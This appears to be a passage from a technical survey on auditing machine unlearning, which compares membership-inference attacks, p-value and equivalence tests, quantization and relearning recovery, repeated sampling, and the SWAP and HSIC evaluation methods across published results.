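With batches of 100, the auditor must have been right every time, and the bound reached its maximum. But a method that leaks heavily looks nearly private when the batches hold 500. Part of the paper's "sharp separation" between certified and uncertified methods could therefore come from auditing them differently. The audits differed because noise makes single pictures very hard to identify, and larger batches give the auditor more information. Gradient ascent still scored above zero with nine batches, so the certified method's zero is some evidence that it leaks less.

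Zeros can also come from models that have little to leak. The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains from there without the forget set. Its proof requires a form of training that reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, so the model had learned little from any picture. Similarly, when the noise in the Hessian-based method grew tenfold, its bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but its test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

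In simpler problems with convex losses, the audit came closer to the certificates but didn't reach them. For a method that only adds noise to the weights, the audit's bound was 2.5 when the certificate permitted 10, and 4.4 when it permitted 20. For a Newton-style method on a logistic loss, the bound was 0, fairly clearly because the noise was far larger than it needed to be. Before noise was added, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was only about 0.003% of what the proof allows for.

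### Audits that use a single training run

Each run of training and unlearning in these experiments took 45 minutes to an hour, even for small networks. To avoid many such runs, auditors of differential privacy have tried to use only one. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) include or leave out many examples at random and then guess which were included. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A perfect score on 100 guesses shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 3.5.

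The method loses some information. In one idealised case from Steinke and colleagues, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 gave a bound of only 2.675, although that accuracy by itself corresponds to an ε of 3.0. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that some leaks escape this kind of audit however well the auditor guesses. They use three toy algorithms, all with an infinite ε:

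- One publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns one answer and has to guess the rest.
- One publishes the entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise nothing. A single run will usually produce nothing.
- One publishes only whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even. That reveals any record to someone who knows all the others, but the auditor doesn't know them.

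Keinan and colleagues also audited DP-SGD with ε set to 2. The auditor could insert chosen gradients and see every intermediate model, yet the average lower bound on ε was 0.49. Testing eight examples on each model coordinate, instead of one, raised it to 0.62. They then let the auditor learn the true answer after each guess, which reduced the interference between examples and raised the bounds further.

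Other researchers have worked on the calculation itself. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) notes that earlier one-run audits fell short even for the basic Gaussian mechanism, which only adds bell-curve noise. It proposes a tighter conversion from guesses to ε. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each guess as a bit sent over a noisy channel and works out when one run can be enough.

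However, some published bounds were too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that Steinke and colleagues calculated a separate bound for each of several numbers of guesses and reported the largest bound. Correcting for that choice lowered the bound by 34% when the theoretical ε was 1 and by 13% when it was 8.

These audits concern training, but the first two toy algorithms have counterparts in unlearning. A method might fail on one record in thousands, or fail badly in one run out of 100. An audit of ten runs would miss the second kind of failure about 90% of the time.

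### Why a high p-value doesn't show that two models match

Low power has an odd effect on TOFU's forget quality. The score is a p-value, so a weaker test improves it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, provide forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions. The usual pass mark is a p-value above 0.05, and the gap between the two distributions that a model can get away with depends on the number of questions:

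| Questions | Smallest gap with a p-value below 0.05 | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A model with a gap of 0.15 easily passes on the smallest forget set and fails by a wide margin on the largest, even though it is equally far from the retrained model on both. A p-value of 0.76 means that gaps at least this large are common when the distributions are identical. It doesn't mean that the distributions are 76% likely to be identical, or even to be close, because gaps this large are also common when they differ.

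Papers often treat the score as if it measured closeness. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes a p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting. It justifies this threshold by citing the dataset's 4,000 instances, but the test uses only the forget questions, and TOFU's standard forget sets have at most 400. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a higher p-value as "signifying more complete forgetting".

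*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) states that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and that its scale depends on the test's power. The paper's method scored 0.77 and 0.92 on the 40-question set with two sizes of model, and every method in the comparison did worse on the 200-question set.

A very powerful test, by contrast, can detect a difference even when that difference reveals nothing about the forgotten data. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compared retrained models with models that had unlearned ten images, using several approximate methods. The test correctly found a difference for every method, since none reproduces retraining exactly, but this result doesn't show whether the remaining difference leaks information about the ten images. Exact equality is the wrong thing to test, whether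 the test is too weak to reject it or so powerful that it always does.

Equivalence testing asks whether the difference is small enough. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then has to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is above the margin, and that it is below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the retrained AUC is known to be 0.5 and the margin is 0.05:

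| Examples in each set | Measured AUC | 90% interval | Different from 0.5? | Equivalent to 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.438–0.572 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.505 | 0.484–0.526 | Not shown | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.510 | 0.508–0.512 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test would pass both of the first two audits, but only the second audit's results justify a pass. Equivalence testing gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to collect more data, whereas forget quality gives them a reason to collect less. Choosing the margin is still a matter of judgement, and an audit that applies the margin to average leakage can pass even when a few people remain exposed.

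Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, use equivalence tests with a margin of ±5 percentage points, and say that unlearning research appears not to have used such tests before. They tested whether SalUn's careful choice of weights matters by comparing it with a random choice and with changing all the weights. On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent in how easily the forgotten class could be recovered from the model's internal representations, but recovery was about 52 points higher in all three than in a retrained model. An equivalence test therefore supports a privacy claim only if it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

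Chen, Gao and colleagues report their attack results as 90% intervals of this kind. On Market-1501, the dataset with 376 forgotten people, they compared five versions of their model with a retrained one, and the intervals for the AUC differences were all within ±0.03. On a smaller dataset, RegDB, one interval ran from 0.011 to 0.106. With a margin of 0.05, their method would pass on Market-1501 but not on RegDB. They note that an interval containing zero doesn't show that the difference is zero.

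### Planting a leak on purpose

The most direct way to learn whether an audit can detect a leak is to run it on a model known to leak, called a positive control. If the audit returns zero on that model, its zeros on other models should not be trusted.

MoME, the method Chen, Gao and colleagues propose, has such a control. It trains a core on the retain set alone and puts what it learns from the full dataset into a branch that can be switched off. With the branch on, the model certainly contains the forgotten data, and the RMIA attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.51 for a retrained model. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features, failed the same check, scoring 0.607 on the leaking model and 0.635 on the retrained one. Chen, Gao and colleagues dropped the probe from their results because it was mostly picking up differences between the people in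 the two sets.

That control is easy to detect because the model had kept everything. They therefore also trained models to retain some of the 676 people the models were supposed to forget. They audited these with RMIA and with their own statistic, Forgetting-Rank, which ranks the model's loss on each picture it was supposed to forget against the losses of five models that never trained on that picture. The average rank should be about 0.5 if the model has forgotten the pictures, and lower if it remembers them.

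| People secretly kept | RMIA AUC (95% interval) | Average rank | Kept people found by ranking individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 (0.482–0.517) | – | – |
| 14 (2%) | 0.531 (0.512–0.550) | 0.510 | 13 of 14 |
| 34 (5%) | 0.542 (0.522–0.562) | 0.479 | 31 of 34 |
| 68 (10%) | 0.562 (0.541–0.585) | 0.482 | 59 of 68 |
| 169 (25%) | 0.635 (0.611–0.659) | 0.465 | 158 of 169 |

The average rank missed the smallest leak and even moved slightly in the wrong direction. But the same data contained evidence of the leak, since 13 of the 14 people with the lowest individual average ranks were people the model had kept.

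Chen, Gao and colleagues count the 2% leak as missed by RMIA too, because its AUC interval overlaps the clean model's. This rule is strict, since the two AUCs are about 2.4 standard errors apart if treated as independent, and many auditors would call that a detection. However, each AUC comes from one trained model, and the AUCs of retrained models on this dataset vary with a standard deviation of 0.013.

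The count of 13 out of 14 also somewhat overstates what the audit could detect, because the auditor knew how many people to look for. Without that number, the auditor would need a cut-off. The paper reports that 2.0% of the properly forgotten people also had the lowest possible rank in the 2% test. That would be about 13 false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all 14 kept people were among the 15 lowest.

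A positive control shows an audit's power only under the conditions in which it was run. The leaks were planted in models that had to forget 90% of the people, and the average ranks of the five clean models had a standard deviation of 0.008. In the main experiments, models had to forget half of the people, and the average ranks of retrained models had a standard deviation of 0.085. The average rank of 0.465 that exposed the 25% leak would not stand out among those retrained models.

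## Does a zero survive changes to the model and other ways of testing it?

A leakage score describes one model under one test. After a release, people compress the model so it runs on cheaper hardware, train it further, ask it the same question many times, or compare it with the previous version. Any of these can reveal a trace of the unlearned data that the original test missed.

### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

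In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve unlearning metrics using a one-billion-parameter language model and TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions. They trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set, presented as questions and answers, biographies or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the AUC of its scores for separating the two groups.

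For robustness, they took roughly 400 models that had been through eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they left out the models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and those that the metric still classified as knowing the facts. They then changed the remaining models in two ways. Quantization stores each weight in only four bits, which adds no information, so the metric shouldn't find more knowledge afterwards:

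robustness to quantization = min(score before / score after, 1).

(The paper's text labels "before" and "after" the other way round, but the formula makes sense only in this order.) Relearning trains the model on the forget set again. That raises the score of any model, including a retrained one, so the formula compares the two increases:

robustness to relearning = min(increase in the retrained model / increase in the unlearned model, 1).

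If relearning raises the score by 0.1 in the retrained model and 0.4 in the unlearned one, the result is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The unlearned model regained the facts much faster than the retrained model learned them, which suggests that unlearning had not fully removed them.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
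| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Attack: Zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Attack: loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Attack: Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Attack: Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of a text the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. Except for Min-K%++, the four membership attacks distinguish the two groups of models about as well as extraction strength does, but their scores are much less stable. A quantization result of 0.48 means the score roughly doubled in a typical model once its weights were rounded.

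With only 30 models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the differences among the top few metrics mean little. The test is also easy, because one group had trained on all the facts and the other on none of them. A metric could pass it and still miss a model that remembers 5% of the forget set.

### How compression and further training bring a signal back

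The simplest kind of 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, which is one eighth of the largest weight. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25. Suppose the original model has a weight of 30 and unlearning raises it to 33. Both values round to 25, so the compressed model loses the change. With eight bits the step is about 1.6, so the two weights round to 29.7 and 32.8 and the change survives.

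Unlearning is vulnerable to coarse rounding because developers keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other abilities. *MUSE* uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with 0.0003. After rounding, many of the unlearned model's weights are the same as those of the original model, which retains information from the forget set.

Further training might reveal knowledge that a model's outputs don't show. Suppose that a model's raw score for an answer is the strength of a stored association plus an offset that all the forgotten answers share. In the original model, the association is 8 and the offset is 0. A retrained model never learned the association, so both are 0. Unlearning could produce the same score of 0 by leaving the association at 8 and lowering the offset to −8. An attack that uses only the outputs would find no difference between the unlearned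 and retrained models. But training the unlearned model on ten of the forgotten questions might push the offset back towards 0, which would also restore the answers to the other 390. The retrained model would have to learn all 400 from scratch.

Real networks are not this tidy, but Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, explain their relearning results in a similar way. They argue that a single pass of fine-tuning realigns the model's outputs but does little to change the knowledge stored deeper inside.

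### PrivLeak after rounding to four bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated six of the *MUSE* methods and compressed the resulting models. These are some of the results for the news articles:

| Model | PrivLeak, full precision | PrivLeak, 4 bits | Forgotten text reproduced, full → 4 bits | Utility, full → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | −99.8 | 58.4 → 34.2 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | −2.2 | 20.8 → 18.5 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
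| Gradient ascent + retain training | 87.1 | −99.1 | 0 → 25.0 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO + retain training | 107.2 | −99.8 | 0.3 → 33.2 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO | 14.5 | −71.6 | 0 → 16.2 | 0 → 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.4 | 24.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

After unlearning with NPO and retain training, the compressed model is almost indistinguishable from the compressed original on all three measures. Rounding moved the retrained model's PrivLeak by only 2.2 points, so it can't explain the reversals alone. Averaged over the methods that protect utility, models at full precision kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and models at four bits kept 83%. Two 4-bit techniques more sophisticated than plain rounding gave similar results on the news data, and 8-bit rounding changed little.

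The two largest reversals, however, began from overshoot, not from zero, so compression only changed the direction of the evidence. Plain NPO comes closest to a failed zero. Its PrivLeak of 14.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.54 with the usual baseline of 0.47, and compressing the model to four bits lowered the AUC to 0.13. The full-precision model had a utility of 0, and rounding its weights partly repaired it. Someone who downloaded a model that looked both destroyed and safe could therefore restore some of its abilities, and the leak, with a standard compression tool.

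None of the usable models in the news experiment had a PrivLeak near zero, so these results can't show how often a near-zero score that reflects real unlearning would survive compression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a method they call SURE, which makes larger updates to selected parts of the model. On the Harry Potter books, a model trained with gradient ascent, retain training and SURE had a PrivLeak of −6.4 before compression and −6.3 after it. The score was stable and close to zero, but the model's score on a trivia test fell from 9.1 to 0. The holdout set for those books is also doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.

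### Later tests of the metrics

Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test of the metrics on the same benchmark with 150 unlearned models. They objected that Dorna and colleagues' formulas penalise a score only when it rises. Rounding can also damage a model's writing, which lowers some scores for reasons unrelated to memory, and the original formula counts that as perfect robustness. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

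robustness to quantization = 1 − |score after − score before| / (score after + score before).

The four attacks then scored 0.88 to 0.94 for quantization, but 0.43 to 0.53 for relearning. The new formula partly explains the better quantization results, since a score that doubles gets 0.67 under it and 0.5 under the old one. But it can't account for Min-K%'s rise from 0.48 to 0.92. Most of that rise probably comes from the choice of models, so how fragile an attack score looks depends on which unlearned models a researcher tests.

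They also proposed a score that looks inside the model, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). It uses activation patching, which copies the internal signals of one model into another at a chosen layer. The recipient is always the original model, which still knows how to turn those signals into the forgotten answer:

1. Copy in the signals from the retrained model and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls.
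2. Copy in the signals from the unlearned model instead and measure the fall again.
3. Divide the second fall by the first, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

In one example the answer was "historical fiction", and the model had been trained to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the retrained model's signals lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The weighted average over all the layers that held the fact was 0.21, so most of the fact was still there. A simpler technique, which tests whether the answer can be read directly from each layer, gave 0.80 for the same example, which would have suggested that the fact was mostly erased.

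UDS had the highest faithfulness (0.97) and robustness (0.93) of the 20 metrics in the study. It needs the weights of all three models, and it can't detect overshoot because its score is capped at 1, as Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Open-MMUnlearning* on a model that takes images as well as text. Their five attack scores again held up better under quantization (0.75 to 1.00) than under relearning (0.30 to 0.89). Other rankings differed from those in the text-only test by Dorna and colleagues. The truth ratio scored 0.99 for relearning, compared with 0.43 in the earlier test, and the best metric overall was BLEU, a simple count of overlapping words and phrases. A metric that is reliable on one kind of model may therefore not be reliable on another.

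Their comparison of unlearning methods also shows that a broken model can score well on robustness. Plain gradient ascent had the best robustness score of the ten methods, 0.88, but its utility was 0.07. If a model can't answer anything, attempts to recover the forgotten answers will fail. The combined forgetting score in the same table is weak evidence too, since a model that had never been through unlearning scored 0.687 and one that had never seen the forget set scored 0.696.

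### High forgetting with almost no privacy

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU. In their table, higher is better for every score. The forgetting score rises as the model reproduces less of the forget set, and the privacy score rises as the results of four membership attacks get closer to those on a retrained model.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
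|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU (scrambles internal signals) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with retain training, forgot almost everything, with a forgetting score of 0.97, and ended with less privacy than the original model. Dorna and colleagues attribute this to overshoot. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because a model can get partway to a correct answer without having seen it, so 0.97 is far too high for a method meant to imitate retraining. The overall score still rewards forgetting beyond 0.31, and a method could in principle beat the retrained model's overall score of 0.58.

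The scores in the privacy column depend on how the researchers chose each method's settings as well as on the methods themselves. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials per method and chose the best by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer would rarely have the retrained model and matched holdout set that the privacy score requires. When Lee, Kim and Jo included privacy in choosing settings on the same benchmark, GradDiff's combined attack score was 0.79 and NPO's was 0.88. The two studies may differ in other details, but GradDiff's change from 0.003 to 0.79 suggests that the stopping point matters more than which method is used. The higher scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lee, Kim and Jo used the same score to choose the model and to evaluate it.

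### Answers that return under repeated sampling

Most tests of what a language model retains after unlearning use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. Chatbots usually pick at random from the likely words, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If an unlearned model gives the forgotten answer in 1% of its responses, greedy decoding will probably never produce it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 72% chance (1 − 0.99^128) of seeing it at least once.

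Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a metric. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* random ones. They drew 200 answers to each TOFU question and used a language model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
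| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.21 with one answer to 0.75 with 128. But the retrained model, which has never seen these invented authors, also reaches 0.62 with 128 attempts, presumably because many of the answers, such as a profession or a plain yes, are easy to guess. The leak is the difference between NPO and retraining, which was 0.04 with one answer and 0.12 with 128, or about 31% and 47% of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. Repeated sampling therefore exposes more of what NPO left behind, but far less than the raw score suggests.

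A question from the *MUSE* news articles shows the same thing. It asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus line to the town of Hel, and the answer is 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues found this answer among 64 samples from several unlearned models, but also among 64 samples from the retrained model.

The leak@k paper's own method repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set. The paper presents the resulting near-zero leak@k as the absence of leakage. This is an excellent result for a developer who wants to suppress the facts, but it is too low for privacy. A model that never learned the facts would guess the right answer at least once in 128 attempts 62% of the time, so a model that almost never does has plainly been trained to avoid it.

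### The label a removed class receives

When the forget set is an entire class, the usual attack checks whether the model still assigns confidence to the removed label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, looked at the remaining labels. An image classifier trained without automobiles usually classifies one as a truck. A model that was trained on automobiles and then unlearned them may no longer output the automobile label, but it often still distinguishes them from trucks.

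Their attack trains a simple classifier on the model's raw score for "truck", using test pictures of trucks and of the other remaining classes. It then counts how many automobile pictures pass for trucks. With automobiles removed from CIFAR-10, about 90% passed on retrained models, but only 11% on a model unlearned with the sparsity method of Jia and colleagues. The next table gives their main CIFAR-10 results for removing a single class:

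| Model | Usual attack: forget examples not flagged as training data | Examples that pass for the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 95.3% |
| Sparsity method | 100% | 14.2% |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 9.6% |
| SCRUB | 85.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5% | 84.8% |
| TREW (their own method) | 97.7% | 95.8% |

The sparsity method matches retraining exactly on the usual attack, with no forget examples flagged, but differs from it by 81 points on the new one. TREW does well on the new attack because it trains the model to give each removed picture a mixture of the remaining labels, weighted towards similar classes. The new attack measures something close to this, so TREW was likely to score well. Under U-LiRA, with three reference models of each kind, an attacker could still identify TREW's models 71% of the time, about the same as SCRUB's 72%.

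An outsider who learns that a classifier was once trained to recognize automobiles harms nobody. But in a face-recognition system each class is a person, so the same trace would show that someone had been enrolled and then removed.

### Comparing the model before and after

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses a classifier's confidence in the correct label before and after unlearning. Confidence tends to stay high for retained examples, stay lower for unseen examples, and start high but drop for forgotten examples. The attacker trains a similar pair of models to learn these patterns, then sorts examples into the three groups. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

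When the developer unlearned by retraining from scratch, the attack sorted 92.5% of examples correctly on TinyImageNet, 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.3% on CINIC-10, another image dataset. With gradient ascent, it sorted 82.9% correctly on TinyImageNet. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to approximate methods not completely removing the forget set's influence, so some forgotten examples still look like retained ones. In this setting, a method that forgets more thoroughly can make the forget set easier to find.

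The people whose data stays in the model may also lose some protection. An older attack, ML-Leaks, recognised 72% of the retained TinyImageNet pictures as training data before retraining. Afterwards it recognised 83% according to one of the paper's tables and 86% according to another. These figures count only retained pictures, so the attack may have started to label more pictures of every kind as training data. An increase in false positives would show this, but the tables don't include them.

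*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why access to a second version of the model could help an attacker find retained data. The model has memorised its retained examples, so when it forgets something else, its confidence in them barely changes, while its confidence in unseen examples changes more. The attacker could be the person who requested the deletion, who has a good reason to query the model before and after to check that it happened.

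A leakage score computed on the unlearned model alone cannot detect this. The (ε, δ) definition cannot capture it either, because it compares the unlearned model only with a retrained one. Fu and colleagues tested three defences: returning labels without confidences, training with differential privacy, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best trade-off between protection and accuracy.

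### When a fragile score is still correct

Dorna and colleagues treat a score that rises after compression as unreliable. But if rounding the weights restores the model's memory of the forget set, a low score before compression and a high score after can both be correct. A metric that stayed low throughout would then be rated robust despite being wrong about the compressed model.

The consequences depend on what the attacker can access. Anyone who has the weights can round them, so a test on the rounded model is also a test on the original weights, and the (ε, δ) definition covers every such test. If compression brings back a signal that a compressed retrained model lacks, the unlearned weights already contained the trace, and a zero obtained by querying the model can't support a claim about its weights. But if the developer keeps the weights private and serves only the full-precision model,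 outsiders can't exploit a trace that appears only after rounding. The zero may then be accurate for them until the developer serves a compressed version to save money.

Recoverable knowledge and membership leakage are also different properties. A model can know a forgotten fact because the retain set contains it, in which case that knowledge is not evidence of who was in the forget set. GradDiff shows the reverse, leaving little knowledge in the model but providing almost no privacy. The two kinds of score also differ in Lee, Kim and Jo's results. NPO did well on the attacks (0.88, where 1 matches retraining) but had a UDS of 0.62, below the 0.77 that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted copy of its own predictions, had a UDS of 0.87 but an attack score of only 0.09. A publisher who wants its facts out of the model would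 therefore prefer UNDIAL, while a patient who wants to hide that a hospital used their record would prefer NPO.

Jebreel and colleagues argued in 2026 that membership inference is a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions, partly because forgotten records are usually rare among the records an attacker might try. If an attacker tested equal numbers of forgotten and unseen examples on the SRAGU model described earlier, about 89% of the examples flagged as forgotten would really be forgotten. If only one candidate in 1,000 came from the forget set, the figure would fall to about 0.8%. If the attacker had already narrowed the candidates so that one in ten came from the forget set, it would be 48%. The threat is therefore more serious for someone whose employer or insurer already suspects that their record is in the forget set.

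The same attack can be useful to an auditor even if it is nearly useless to outsiders. Auditors know which records the model was supposed to forget and can test equal numbers of forgotten and unseen records, so the attack can still show a developer that unlearning left something behind. But a zero from a weak attack gives the developer only weak evidence that unlearning worked.

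## Which properties should a metric have before its zero is believed?

A leakage score should at least give a retrained model a zero. Several common scores don't, such as the count of flagged forget examples. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, designed a score that provably does. (The version presented at NeurIPS in 2025 has a new title, *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.)

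### A game that retraining always wins

Cryptographers often judge a protocol by how well an adversary can do in a precisely defined game. The game for unlearning works like this:

1. Divide a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a holdout set, with the last two equal in size.
2. Train a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearn the forget set.
3. Give the adversary the unlearned model and examples that come either all from the forget set or all from the holdout set.
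4. The adversary guesses which set they came from.

The adversary's advantage is

| average over all splits of [Pr(guesses "forget" when it is) − Pr(guesses "forget" when it isn't)] |.

An adversary's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 if the adversary is always right. Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can achieve, so a perfect unlearning method scores 1.

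Retraining always has zero advantage, a property Tu and colleagues call zero grounding. The proof pairs each split of the data with one that swaps the equal-sized forget and holdout sets and keeps the same retain set. Retraining uses only the retain set, so it produces the same models in both splits. If a biased attack guesses "forget" for 70% of group A and 40% of group B, its advantage is 0.3 when A is the forget set and B the holdout set, and −0.3 when they are swapped. The advantages in each pair cancel, so the total is zero for any attack.

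Nobody can run every split, so the proposed SWAP test uses one pair of splits. The auditor trains a model on the retain set plus a set A and unlearns A, then trains another on the retain set plus a set B and unlearns B. Retraining still scores exactly zero when the two signed differences are averaged.

A and B don't have to be alike for this to work. In an earlier example, the forget texts were 0.5 harder than the holdout texts and residual memory lowered their losses by 0.5, which gave a misleading AUC of 0.5. In the swapped split, the forgotten texts are the easier ones, so difficulty and memory both make their losses lower than the holdout losses, and the AUC is 0.24. The two AUCs average 0.37, close to the 0.36 that equally hard texts would have given.

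Swapping the forget and holdout sets ensures that no example is in the same set both times. With two random splits, some examples would be in the forget set both times and others in the holdout set both times. An adversary with a list of those examples could wait for one to appear and look up the answer, which would give it an advantage of 1 against any method, including retraining.

Tu and colleagues illustrate the difference from simply subtracting the retrained model's result. An attack gives each of six examples a score and guesses "forget" if the score is at least 0.5. One imperfect method leaves a trace that raises the scores of forgotten examples by 0.1, and a worse one raises them by 0.2. The table shows the attack's advantage on each split, with signs:

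| Method | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | SWAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Small trace | 0 | +1/3 | 1/6 |
| Larger trace | +1/3 | +1/3 | 1/3 |

If D, E and F are the forget set, all three methods get the same score, so subtracting the retrained model's score would give both imperfect methods a zero. The fixed threshold is part of the problem. On the same split, the three AUCs are 0.56, 0.61 and 0.72, so comparing AUCs, as PrivLeak does, would have revealed both traces.

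### Why a good score need not mean retraining

Zero grounding works in one direction only. Retraining guarantees a zero, but a zero doesn't guarantee that the model resembles a retrained one. The results on CIFAR-10 show how far apart the two can be. The middle column is for models trained with differential privacy at ε = 600, and the last gives 1 minus the AUC for ordinary training:

| Method | Quality, ordinary training | Quality, private training | 1 − AUC |
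|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.932 | 0.380 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 0.953 | 0.299 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.945 | 0.268 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 0.888 | 0.981 | 0.244 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.488 |

A model that had forgotten nothing scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. With private training, models that had undergone no unlearning scored 0.932, and 0.972 at ε = 50. Those models had probably memorised little, so their high scores may accurately reflect their leakage, but the scores can't be evidence of successful unlearning because no unlearning had taken place.

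By AUC, shown in the last column, doing nothing looks better than all six approximate methods in the study, and SSD looks worst. Tu and colleagues treat this as a defect of the AUC. But an attack with SSD's AUC of 0.756 must have some threshold with an advantage of at least 0.30, because an attack whose largest advantage is *J* can have an AUC of at most 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. SSD's quality of 0.888 implies an advantage of only 0.11, so the attacks behind the quality score may have used poor thresholds and missed a leak.

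The definition is based on the best efficient adversary, but the experiments could try only a few standard attacks, all of which judge one example at a time. Tu and colleagues point out that a real attacker could pool evidence across examples, such as pictures from the same web page, which a developer would probably have collected together or not at all.

The SWAP test also requires a second model trained on the holdout set. For a large commercial model, this would take about as much compute as retraining, so the test is better suited to comparing methods in a laboratory. The ranking of methods was mostly stable when the experiment used less data, but the scores changed. Gradient ascent scored 0.124 with a tenth of the data and 0.656 with all of it. A small trial can help a developer choose a method, but it can't show how much the full-size model leaks.

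### Testing a group without a retrained model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, do pool the evidence, and they need neither a retrained model nor a trained attack. Their test assumes that training on a group of examples leaves a shared trace in how the model represents them:

1. Take a group of forgotten examples, such as 1,000 pictures, and split it into two random halves.
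2. Record the model's internal activations and compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the halves. HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence, and values near zero suggest independence.
3. Shuffle one half 200 times, recomputing HSIC each time.
4. Do the same for a group of retained examples and a group of unseen ones, then check which group's values the forgotten group's values resemble more.

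The test exposed a difference that an ordinary attack missed. These are results for CIFAR-10 after removing a random tenth of the training data:

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the forget set | Forgotten groups judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.30 | 93.3% | 94% |
| Random labels | 0.29 | 98.6% | 83% |
| SalUn | 0.29 | 98.5% | 52% |
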